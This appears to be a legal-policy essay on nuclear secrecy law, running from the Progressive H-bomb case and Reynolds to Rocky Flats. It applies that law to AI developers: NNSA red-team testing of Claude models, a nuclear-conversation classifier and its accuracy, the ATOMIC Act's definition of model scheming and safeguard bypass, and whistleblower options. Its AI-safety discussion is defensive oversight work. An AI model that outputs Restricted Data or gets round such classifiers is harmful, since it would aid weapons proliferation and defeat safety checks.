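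The other decision was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren gave three reasons for treating *The Progressive* differently. The Pentagon Papers were historical, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no statute had specifically authorized an injunction. The last reason is the strongest. Justice Byron White had voted for the newspapers partly because Congress had not authorized the restraint, whereas the Atomic Energy Act does authorize injunctions. The magazine objected that the Act forbids people to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data but does not mention publishing it. Warren thought those verbs plainly included printing it in a magazine. Two law professors, Edgar and Schmidt, had searched the Act's legislative history in 1973 and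 found nothing on the question.

Warren also held that he could have granted the injunction without the Act, because publication would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable damage", a phrase from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case. This is harder to accept, because Justice William Brennan wrote in the same case that "surmise or conjecture" could never justify a prior restraint, and Warren himself wrote that the article "could possibly" help a country to move faster. Nor would the damage have been immediate, since another government would first have had to read the article, decide to use it and spend years building a weapon.

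The judge seems to have based his decision on the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe the First Amendment, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly ruling against the government might help cause a nuclear war. This is a reasonable way to think about an irreversible catastrophe, and it explains why someone who cared about a free press could still sign the order. But the reasoning has no obvious limit, because almost any restraint looks justified if the feared harm is large enough and nobody asks how likely it is.

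He saw little harm to public debate either, because he could find "no plausible reason" why citizens needed the technical details. The editors answered that the details were their evidence. They wanted to show that the government's secrecy gave the public a false sense of security, and without publishing the supposed secret, they could not show that it was easy to find.

Warren tried to avoid the ruling. At the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, which counted half of the country's Nobel laureates among its members, he offered to send the dispute to five mediators, including weapons scientists and members of the press. The Federation also urged the magazine to consider the damage it might do to arms control and press freedom, and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The magazine refused mediation. Press' *Judge, in landmark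 decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) reports that the magazine's lawyer, Earl Munson, called its First Amendment rights not negotiable, and that Warren said he had hoped to avoid "a dangerous precedent".

### The library shelves and the Hansen letter

The government's claim that the information was secret soon weakened because of a report in the public library at Los Alamos, the New Mexico town where scientists had designed the first atomic bombs. In May 1978 a Harvard student named Dmitri Rotow had found a weapons report there and written a paper about it, and the Energy Department classified the paper. A year later, with the injunction in force, he returned on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union to look for more. He found and copied another report, and a librarian who noticed him discovered that the government had declassified it by mistake.

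Representative Paul McCloskey, who recounted the episode in his additional views to the House report, thought that putting a document on a library shelf could itself declassify its contents. The government held that the mistake did not change their legal status. Even if the government was right about the law, the report's availability in the library weakened the government's factual case, because a foreign agent could have read it there unnoticed.

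The magazine meanwhile asked the Supreme Court to order a faster appeal. The court refused on July 2 because the magazine had been slow to file its papers. The federal appeals court in Chicago heard argument on September 13, almost six months after the injunction.

On August 27, while the case was still in court, Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer with an amateur interest in nuclear weapons, sent an 18-page letter about weapon design to three members of Congress and several newspapers. He thought the department let its own famous scientists publish the basic concepts while threatening private citizens who repeated them. The letter contained much the same information as Morland's article. The department classified it and tried to warn all its recipients. On September 15 the government obtained an order stopping *The Daily Californian*, a student-oriented newspaper in Berkeley,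 from printing the letter. The next day the *Madison Press Connection* in Wisconsin, which was not among the known recipients, printed it in full.

The Justice Department dropped the case on September 17 and asked the courts to lift both orders. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 in a one-word decision, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

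The parties reached a final settlement in September 1980. The court released about 95% of the sealed record, and the government agreed not to prosecute anyone. The magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000. Warren refused to remove his orders from the record.

### What the government gave away

The Energy Department's policy was neither to confirm nor to deny articles about weapon design, because a foreign reader who finds several competing accounts does not know which to believe. The government broke that policy in two public affidavits to get the injunction. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, stated that Morland's description of the basic principles was generally correct. Jack Rosengren, a weapons consultant to the department, swore that the article went far beyond any other publication in identifying the design that the United States used.

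Four scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois complained to Senator John Glenn in April 1979 that Rosengren's affidavit was itself a serious disclosure. The department classified their letter and kept it classified until March 19, 1980, the day before a congressional hearing on the case, even though national publications had already printed it in full. The department maintained that the affidavit had never been secret.

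The scientists' point was sound, and a federal appeals court had made it in another context. In *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), the court observed that readers discount rumors from unnamed sources but believe an official in a position to know. Morland was a writer without scientific training, but his theory gained credibility when the Secretary of Defense in effect vouched for it in the lawsuit.

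A halt in publication can also reveal secret research. In early 1942 a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that the leading American nuclear scientists had stopped publishing. He inferred that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb.

The government had reasons to file affidavits publicly, so it is unfair to treat them as simple carelessness. A judge cannot restrain a publication without evidence that it is dangerous, and an article about a bomb is dangerous mainly if it is correct. The government could have filed every statement in secret, but then it would have been asking for an unprecedented restraint on the press without telling the public why.

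### Enforcement after the case

The Energy Department told the House Committee on Government Operations in June 1980 that the Act had "served as an effective legal mechanism" and that only "unfortunate factual developments" had defeated it. The claim has some merit, since two judges had enforced the law when the government asked, and the injunction held back Morland's article for almost six months. The department also had good reason to want secrecy, because a court can't undo the disclosure of a design once foreign governments have seen it. Many countries had agreed in 1968 to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Hewlett's files show that officials had worried since 1960 about small enrichment plants that a country could hide.

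An injunction binds only the people a court can identify in advance. Hansen wrote his letter because of the lawsuit, and one unexpected recipient made two court orders pointless by publishing it. The same thing would happen much faster today because anyone with a copy can post it online.

Justice Department and FBI officials told Congress in March 1980 that they had little hope of convicting private citizens, because they would have to prove intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that injury would follow. The criminal inquiry stayed open anyway. When McCloskey asked Fygi whether the threat of using the law was now a more important weapon than the law itself, Fygi said this "may very well be true" but denied that it was a deliberate policy.

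The threat affected the department's own scientists most. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, wrote three affidavits for the court, and the laboratory investigated him for allegedly putting classified information in one of them. He and a colleague, Ray Kidder, also sent a memo to the regents of the University of California, which ran the laboratory, and the department immediately classified it. McCloskey counted nine people whose writings the department had classified even though they believed in good faith that their writings contained only public information. Six of the nine were government employees, who thought the department was using classification for political purposes. None of them went to prison, but for months they did not know whether they would. An AI engineer whose employer works with the Energy Department could be in the same position.

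McCloskey introduced a bill under which lawfully published data, and anything derived from it, would not have counted as Restricted Data. The bill would also have required proof that a private defendant specifically intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The "reason to believe" offense is still in the Act.

### The doctrine since 1979

The case settled very little law. Warren's opinion was a preliminary ruling by a trial judge, which binds no other court, and the appeals court never reviewed it. He did not directly address the born-secret doctrine, although he upheld the statute as neither vague nor overbroad "as applied to this case". He also did not address whether the government could have punished the magazine after publication, which the First Amendment permits more readily than a prior restraint. Other judges may still follow his reasoning if they find it persuasive.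 *United States v. Progressive Inc* (Parker 2009) says that the opinion continues to provide precedent for later decisions on classification, which is right only in this weaker sense.

The constitutional objections are therefore still unresolved. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who represented the press, told the House subcommittee that the government should have to prove that publication would surely cause direct and immediate harm, not just that the material belonged to a restricted category. He also thought that a secret could not be "rebottled" once it was public. The magazine had also objected on grounds of fair notice, because private citizens have no reliable way to find out which nuclear facts the government has declassified. These arguments seem stronger for a private person who has worked from public sources than for someone with a clearance who passes on what the government told them.

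The Energy Department has since made the doctrine somewhat less automatic for private work. Under its 1998 regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and the decision had to be made personally and in writing. This gives a private author something close to an official decision to challenge, but Quist points out that under the Act itself the information is secret from its creation. The Secretary first used the procedure on June 26, 2001, for certain information about SILEX, a private process for separating isotopes with lasers. Under the same regulations, officials were not to classify information if they significantly doubted the need for secrecy, though Quist questions whether the Act allows them that discretion.

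The department still disputes what authors may draw from public sources. beSpacific's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015) reports that the department's reviewers found Restricted Data in a book by Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb. Ford replied that he had removed any secrets and taken all the technical information from public sources. Unlike Morland, he had once been authorized to see Restricted Data, so the department could argue that he knew which public accounts were true. A reader of Document E, the transcript that touches on weapon design, may not know this, and an AI may have written the passage.

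## Nuclear-risk tests of AI models and what may be said about them

An AI developer cannot fully test on its own whether its model reveals nuclear weapon secrets. Without clearances, its staff do not know which facts are secret, and they may not be able to tell a working design from a plausible mistake. Cleared government scientists can judge the model's answers, but their judgment may itself be secret, because confirming that a design is right tells the reader how a weapon works. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in December 2024 in the system card for its o1 model, a published account of the model's tests and safeguards. It wrote that it had no access to classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess some critical steps in building a nuclear weapon, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Energy Department.

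### Testing in a top-secret environment

Anthropic says its formal partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began in February 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts began testing Claude 3 Sonnet that April and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot program that was to run until February 2025. They tried to get the models to help with harmful projects such as developing a weapon. The tests took place in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model.

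Anthropic explained in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that "NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic" in order "to protect sensitive nuclear information". This restriction makes sense even for results that describe no design. Suppose NNSA's scientists asked a model twenty questions about a weapon and marked each answer right or wrong. Anyone who had both the answers and the marks would know which answers to believe. The government made the mistake of revealing this kind of information in 1979, when it vouched for Morland's article in affidavits. A single overall score reveals much less to a spy, but it is also less useful to a company that wants to fix the model.

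### A classifier built without sharing secrets

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes its purpose as distinguishing scientists who ask about reactors from spies looking for weapons secrets.

NNSA staff spent about a year testing Claude models, then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and Anthropic turned it into the classifier.

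Testing the classifier was harder because NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

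In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the 300 prompts were concerning and roughly 80 were benign, which is a small sample for measuring false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of benign conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of the 80. Most real conversations about nuclear subjects are presumably harmless, so even a 3% false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct warnings.

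The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a share of real traffic. It flagged conversations about Middle East events that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic did not publish a detection rate for real traffic.

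An employee cannot use the classifier to determine whether a transcript is Restricted Data. A user with bad intentions may get only textbook physics from the model, and a model could in principle output a secret while helping with what looks like a student's homework.

### What system cards disclose

Anthropic's May 2025 system card devotes one paragraph to nuclear and radiological risks and about a dozen pages to biological ones. In that paragraph, Anthropic says that it does not test for nuclear and radiological risks internally and does not publish the results of NNSA's tests. The biological pages describe how each test worked and what the models scored. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. On a set of 33 questions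 about biological weapons, the model beat human experts on 17.

Anthropic also publishes fairly specific cyber results. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic names the tests, such as ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them.

Nuclear weapons have become less prominent in how Anthropic defines its risk thresholds. In 2025 its threshold for weapons risk covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for all four. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's 2026 safety policy, describes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. For weapons, Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used two chemical and biological threat models. That card reports that chemical experts rated the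 help they got as at or near specialist level, and it lists the model's weaknesses, such as arithmetic errors.

Anthropic withholds some biological results that it considers sensitive, but it has those results and decides which to publish. An employee who suspects the company of playing down a biological risk can therefore compare its public statements with its internal scores. If the suspicion is about a nuclear risk, the employee may have only a summary from NNSA, and the people who could confirm the suspicion have clearances and could be prosecuted for confirming it publicly.

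### Could a model be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the Atomic Energy Act may already cover what AI models write. Citing the born-secret doctrine and the *Progressive* case, they conclude that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it learned everything from public sources. They think there is "a high chance" of liability.

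The argument also extends to models with downloadable weights. If anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights, or perhaps only the ones that store those secrets, might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. If a company keeps the weights private and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers are Restricted Data.

The first difficulty is deciding who communicates a secret when a model's answer contains it. The Act punishes people and organizations, so the offender would have to be the company or the user. The company is the more natural candidate because its servers send the answer. But nobody at the company has read the answer, and it is odd to say the company knowingly passed on a secret that none of its staff knew it had. The user who asks the question is the recipient, but plainly communicates the secret if they then post the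 answer online.

When a company offers a model's weights for download, it sends the user a file, and the user generates answers on their own computer. The company has communicated Restricted Data only if the file already contains it. Zhang and Henderson's suggestion that only some of the weights might be secret would be hard to apply, because what a neural network learns is usually spread over many weights that also serve other purposes.

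The two general disclosure offenses also require at least "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson note that Judge Warren, in the *Progressive* case, seemed to treat this as proven once he found the information dangerous. They suggest that a court could reason the same way about a developer, especially one that had predicted the danger. Their example is Anthropic, which said in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to the cyber and weapons risks it had warned about a year earlier.

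This part of the argument is weaker. Warren was deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, and officials had told the magazine's editors exactly which article worried them. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read very similar words in the Espionage Act to require bad faith. A company can predict that future models might be dangerous without knowing that a particular answer is secret or that a particular reader will misuse it. It is also hard to accuse a company of bad faith if it makes that prediction, has its model tested and adds a filter.

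The warning would be more damaging to a company that later released the weights of the model it had warned about, since it could not take them back. A private notice from NNSA that certain answers contained secrets would be even more damaging if the company kept providing those answers. If courts treated general public warnings as evidence of guilt, lawyers would advise developers not to give any, and a developer that had said nothing would be at less legal risk than one that had been candid about an identical model.

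Under an Energy Department rule, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify private information. This is another obstacle to classifying a chatbot's answers, because neither official could review them one at a time. The rule offers less protection for transcripts from NNSA's own tests, since those are not purely private and the testers' questions may contain secrets.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish a clear testing process and thresholds for when a model raises a nuclear secrecy problem. They note that informal talks with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium, which remains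 much harder to get than a description of a bomb.

### The ATOMIC Act

The U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would turn the voluntary tests into a formal program. Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced the bill on July 27, 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the national laboratories would test whether advanced models generate sensitive nuclear information, bypass safeguards or behave deceptively. Developers that invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years would have to provide secure access and technical information. Deseret News reports that the requirement could also apply to developers that use an enormous amount of computing power.

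The bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" to include a model's generation of Restricted Data, help that is likely to serve the unlawful development of a nuclear weapon, and scheming by a model in connection with weapons or nuclear facilities. This definition supports Zhang and Henderson's premise that a model can produce Restricted Data, but it does not establish that the developer commits a crime when this happens.

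The Energy Department would report to Congress on trends and risks within a year, and then annually during the program's seven-year term. The sponsors promise to protect companies' trade secrets, but their announcement does not mention protection for employees or what a developer could tell the public about its results. The reports would help legislators learn of a danger, but the public might see little if the department classified the important parts.

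### Document E

The engineer, who has no clearance, may not be able to tell whether Document E, the transcript that touches on nuclear weapon design, is Restricted Data. If it contains only general physics or history, it probably is not.

The Atomic Energy Act probably does not stop the engineer from keeping the transcript, but the Espionage Act is a risk. It punishes people who willfully keep national defense information they are not entitled to have and fail to hand it over to an official entitled to receive it. Courts have generally applied that law to information the government keeps closely held, and a commercial model's output may not qualify. The safest course is to leave the transcript on the company's system, ask for access to be restricted and make no personal copy. Rerunning the prompt to get a clearer answer would create more material that carries the same legal risk.

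Reporting the transcript internally carries a less obvious risk. The Act's third disclosure offense requires no expectation of harm. Its wording covers employees of any federal agency's contractors and does not say that they must have clearances. Several leading AI developers have federal contracts. An engineer at one of them could commit the offense by showing the page to a colleague if the engineer has reason to believe that it is Restricted Data and that the colleague is not authorized to see it. The maximum penalty is a $12,500 fine, with no prison term.

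The engineer can avoid this by reporting where the transcript is, when the model wrote it, and its subject, without repeating the technical passage. The report should go to the person who handles classified matters or deals with NNSA, if the company has one. A manager who is told that "the model answered a detailed question about weapon design" knows enough to restrict access and call the government.

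If the company does nothing, the engineer can take the same description to Congress or to the Energy Department, which can decide whether the passage is secret. No statute provides a special reporting channel for an uncleared employee of a private AI company. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act provides a route to the intelligence committees, but only for employees and contractors of intelligence agencies.

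The engineer could telephone one of the armed services committees, which oversee NNSA, describe the problem in general terms and ask to speak to staff with the right clearance. Members of Congress do not need clearances, but their staff do. The committee can then arrange to collect the transcript securely or ask NNSA to retrieve it from the company. Emailing the transcript to a congressional office would be a mistake, because uncleared staff might open it.

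### Protection for nuclear workers

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 bars employers in the nuclear industry from retaliating against a worker who tells them about a suspected violation of that Act or the Atomic Energy Act, refuses to take part in one, or testifies about one before Congress. The worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can go to federal court if the department has not issued a final decision within a year.

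If Zhang and Henderson are right that a model can violate the Atomic Energy Act, a report of Document E could be the kind of report that section 211 protects. But the section doesn't cover most AI developers. It covers nuclear license holders, license applicants, and their contractors; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its contractors; and the Energy Department and the contractors it indemnifies against nuclear accidents.

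An AI company that tests a model with NNSA is unlikely to have that kind of indemnity. A company that sells its model to a nuclear power company might count as a license holder's contractor, but a court could doubt that Congress meant to cover a software supplier whose employee complains about something else. The organizations that run the national laboratories generally have the indemnity, so a laboratory scientist who reports a violation in a nuclear test of a model may have protection that an engineer at the model's developer lacks.

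A separate federal law, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, may protect the engineer. It covers employees of most federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager. State law may help too. Zhang and Henderson warn that the Atomic Energy Act may override state rules on nuclear information, but the Supreme Court has been more willing to allow state claims by whistleblowers. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant, had lost her job after reporting radioactive contamination. The Court unanimously held that neither federal control of nuclear safety nor the federal whistleblower provision prevented her from suing under state law for emotional distress.

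Section 211 does not protect a worker who deliberately violates the Atomic Energy Act without the employer's direction. A laboratory scientist who tells a supervisor that a test broke the rules would still be protected, but one who gives a reporter a transcript they know is Restricted Data would probably lose that protection, even if the transcript proved that the test was dangerous.

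## Government secrecy that hid negligence, from Reynolds to Rocky Flats

A laboratory scientist who reveals that a nuclear test was dangerous can lose legal protection because the evidence is secret. That loss of protection is easier to justify if officials use secrecy only to protect real secrets. In several American cases, officials also withheld evidence of negligence or unethical experiments, though they did not always need secrecy law to do it.

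### The 1948 crash and the widows' lawsuit

On October 6, 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and broke up over Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. Three of the dead were civilian engineers helping to test secret equipment for flying a plane by remote control. Their widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the official accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

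*The Irony of a Faustian Bargain* (Rudenstine, 2013) recounts that the Air Force had investigated the crash twice. The first investigators did not ask whether the engines had the heat shields that Air Force rules had required since May 1947 to prevent fires. The Air Force reopened the inquiry after a senior executive at RCA, which employed two of the dead engineers, complained about the plane's maintenance record. The second investigation found that the plane had no heat shields and was not safe to fly, and that nobody had properly briefed the civilians on emergency procedures.

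The trial judge, William Kirkpatrick, ordered the government to hand over the documents. The Secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, then formally claimed privilege, a legal right to withhold evidence, because the plane had been on a secret mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing the papers would seriously hamper national security, but offered to let the widows question the survivors about anything unclassified. Kirkpatrick told the government to show the papers to him alone. When it refused, he treated negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court upheld the ruling.

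### The state secrets privilege

The Supreme Court reversed that judgment six to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), and Chief Justice Fred Vinson's majority opinion set out the modern state secrets privilege. Only the government can claim it, through a department head who has personally considered the matter. A judge must then decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should look at the government's claim. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no need can overcome the privilege.

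Vinson reasoned that the report might well mention the secret equipment, since the plane had taken off to test it. He also thought the widows should have accepted the offer to question the crew. The justices therefore upheld the claim without reading the report. Vinson added that a judge should not insist on seeing the evidence, even in private, if the circumstances alone show a reasonable danger.

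Vinson compared the problem to the right against self-incrimination, where a judge cannot force a witness to answer a question in order to find out whether the answer would be incriminating. The comparison is weak because that right protects a witness from the state, which includes the judge, whereas military secrecy protects information from foreign enemies. Vinson also warned that judges must not surrender control of evidence "to the caprice of executive officers", but a judge who can't look at a document has little chance of detecting caprice. Fisher made this objection to the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Statement by Louis Fisher* (2008).

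The widows eventually questioned the survivors and, still without the report, settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award.

### Did the accident report contain secrets?

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s. Judith Palya Loether, who was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, came across it online in February 2000. She expected to find military secrets and found none. She and members of the other two families went back to court, claiming that the government had defrauded the judges in the original case.

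Fisher and Rudenstine both conclude that the report contained no real secrets. It did not describe the equipment, and newspapers had reported the day after the crash that the plane was testing secret electronics. The Justice Department disagreed in its March 2006 brief in *Herring v. United States*, noting that the report named the 3150th Electronics Squadron and revealed that the project needed aircraft able to drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. Such details could have helped a spy learn about the remote-control project, and the department argued that a news story does not amount to official confirmation.

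Judge Legrome Davis, who dismissed the families' lawsuit in 2004, thought the mechanical details might have been more sensitive. The Soviet Union had copied the B-29 from American planes that landed there during the war, so a report on the bomber's faults could have helped Soviet engineers fix their copy. Rudenstine answers that the Soviets already knew about the engine fires and that *The New York Times* had reported the Air Force's efforts to fix them. The accident report also did not explain how to build the heat shields.

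Fisher and Rudenstine have the stronger argument. The Justice Department acknowledged in its brief that it knew of no sign that the B-29's history of engine fires was classified at the time. The only other possible secrets were the squadron's name and a few facts about the mission. The Air Force could have blacked out these minor details and still given the widows the finding about the heat shields, which was strong evidence of the government's negligence.

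It is harder to show that officials lied. Rudenstine argues that the Air Force wanted to avoid embarrassment, while the Justice Department wanted a case that would establish a broad right to withhold documents. He reports that the Air Force gave two false answers to the widows' written questions, which supports his view of the Air Force's motive. The department denied that it had made the military secrets claim to create a test case, noting that the claim took up only a few pages of its 1952 brief. But most of the brief argued for a much wider power to withhold documents, so the denial does not really answer Rudenstine.

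In *Herring v. United States*, Aldisert (2005) explained the appeals court's decision not to reopen the case. The families had to show that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud that was aimed at the court and deceived it. Because they accused officials of lying under oath, they also had to show that the sworn statements had no reasonable truthful reading. Finletter had objected to revealing information about "its operation or performance". The families said "its" meant the secret equipment, but Aldisert thought it more naturally meant the plane, as the widows' own lawyers had assumed in 1952. The report did contain information about how the plane worked, so his statement could be read as true.

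Aldisert therefore did not decide whether disclosing the report would have harmed national security. He added in a footnote that a court deciding that question would owe the government some deference, because it is nearly impossible to know what would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. In May 2006, the Supreme Court declined to hear the families' appeal.

### How the privilege could affect a dismissed engineer

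The government now uses the state secrets privilege to end whole lawsuits as well as to withhold documents, and it can do so even when both parties are private. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991), the estate of a sailor killed by an Iraqi missile sued the companies that had made his ship's defenses. The government intervened, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because nobody could try it without military secrets.

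An AI engineer who is fired for reporting that a developer's model did badly in a classified government test could lose a retaliation claim in the same way. The developer can't claim the privilege, but the government could, and a judge might then dismiss the case if the developer could not defend itself without the test results. A whistleblower statute that lets workers sue would not necessarily prevent such a dismissal.

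The Supreme Court reaffirmed the privilege in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). A prisoner at Guantánamo Bay wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison, widely reported to have been in Poland. The Court dismissed his request because their testimony would have confirmed the location. Thomas (2022) would have dismissed it without examining the secrecy claim, because the prisoner had shown too little need for the evidence. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges must defer to the executive branch "from start to finish".

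Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented and, according to Law & Crime, cited *Reynolds* in warning that officials may use security claims "to shroud major abuses and even ordinary negligence from public view". Justice Elena Kagan proposed letting the contractors describe what happened in the prisoner's cell without saying where the cell was. A judge could similarly have told the widows in *Reynolds* the cause of the crash while withholding the details of the mission. In an AI case, a judge could let a jury hear that managers had ignored a warning without revealing what the government had tested.

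### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. The government owned it, but Dow Chemical ran it until 1975, when Rockwell International took over. Officials and contractors concealed hazards in several ways, and classification was probably not the most important one.

Plutonium metal can catch fire in air. In September 1957, a fire in a Rocky Flats production building burned through the filters and released plutonium into the atmosphere. Officials acknowledged the fire but played down the contamination. Another fire in May 1969 caused tens of millions of dollars in damage and prompted Edward Martell, a chemist in nearby Boulder, to test the soil outside the plant, where he found plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission traced most of it to drums of contaminated oil that had leaked outdoors for years. The main obstacle to discovering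 the contamination had been official reassurance, since Martell could collect soil on public land and did not need classified documents.

Outside regulators had little power over Rocky Flats. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the agency that made the weapons also regulated radiation at its own factories. In *Train v. Colorado Public Interest Research Group* (1976), a case that involved the plant, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not use the Clean Water Act to regulate plutonium and similar materials in its discharges. The Energy Department also maintained that the federal hazardous waste law did not apply to its weapons plants, until a court ruled otherwise in a 1984 case about a Tennessee plant. Security rules also made inspections harder, since visitors to the production areas needed clearances or escorts.

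Classification hid how much plutonium Rocky Flats handled and how much it could not account for. In the 1990s the Energy Department disclosed that about 1.2 metric tons were unaccounted for. Much of this was probably measurement error, or material stuck in pipes and mixed with waste, so the figure does not show how much escaped. Neighbors still had good reason to want the figure, and officials had a plausible reason to keep it secret, because production records can help a foreign government estimate the size of an arsenal.

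James Stone, an engineer whom Rockwell had laid off in 1986, was one of the people who told the FBI about environmental crimes at the plant, and he gave agents 2,300 pages of documents. He also sued Rockwell under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. A jury found against the company, but in *Rockwell International v. United States* (2007) the Supreme Court denied him a share of the money. He had predicted that blocks of concrete mixed with toxic waste would fall apart, and they did, but for a different reason. An employee of an AI company who correctly warns of a danger but mistakes its cause could have a similar problem under a law that rewards original information.

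### The raid and the grand jury

On June 6, 1989, dozens of FBI and EPA agents raided Rocky Flats. They got in by telling managers they were coming for a security briefing. Federal agents had never before raided another federal agency's plant to look for environmental crimes. A grand jury, a group of citizens who decide in secret whether to bring charges, then heard evidence for more than two years.

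In March 1992 Rockwell agreed to plead guilty to ten violations of hazardous waste and water pollution laws and to pay $18.5 million. The prosecutors charged no individuals. According to accounts leaked later that year, the jurors had wanted to indict eight people, including three from the Energy Department. They wrote their own report, but the judge refused to publish it. A Denver newspaper printed parts of it, and the court released an edited version in January 1993.

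The prosecutors defended the deal by saying that the evidence did not support some of the more dramatic allegations, such as secret burning of waste at night, and that prosecuting individuals for practices the Energy Department had tolerated for years would have been unfair. The second argument is reasonable for junior staff but less persuasive for the officials who set the policy. Outsiders cannot easily judge these claims because grand-jury secrecy, rather than classification, still covers much of the evidence. That secrecy protects witnesses and people who are never charged, but here it also stopped jurors from explaining why they disagreed with the prosecutors.

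Neighbors of Rocky Flats sued Dow and Rockwell in 1990 over damage to their property. A jury awarded them $554 million in 2006, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. The companies settled in 2016 for $375 million. The Energy Department had promised to cover such costs, so taxpayers paid for harm the contractors had caused while working for the government.

### Human experiments and a published article

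The motive for secrecy is clearer in a memo of April 17, 1947. In it, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify documents about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and he did not mention foreign enemies. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the atomic bomb program had injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, in most cases without their informed consent. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994, concluded that officials had kept information about human experiments secret partly to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

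James Doyle's case is more ambiguous. Doyle, a political scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, published an article in the journal *Survival* in early 2013 that argued for abolishing nuclear weapons. The laboratory's reviewers had cleared it as unclassified. Soon after it was published, congressional staff asked about it, and the laboratory then decided that it contained classified information. The laboratory dismissed Doyle in July 2014, citing budget cuts. The sequence suggests retaliation but does not prove it. The article did not expose a hidden hazard, so the case is more relevant to the limits of official clearance. An AI researcher at a national laboratory who gets permission to publish may still be punished if the laboratory changes its mind.

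### Rules against classifying misconduct

Since 1972, presidents have forbidden officials to classify information to hide administrative errors or prevent embarrassment, and since 1978, to hide violations of law. Executive Order 13526 contains the current version. The ban concerns the purpose of classification, so if a document reveals both a crime and a real secret, an official may classify it to protect the secret, even though this also hides the crime. A critic who suspects a worse motive will struggle to prove it unless someone wrote it down, as Haywood did.

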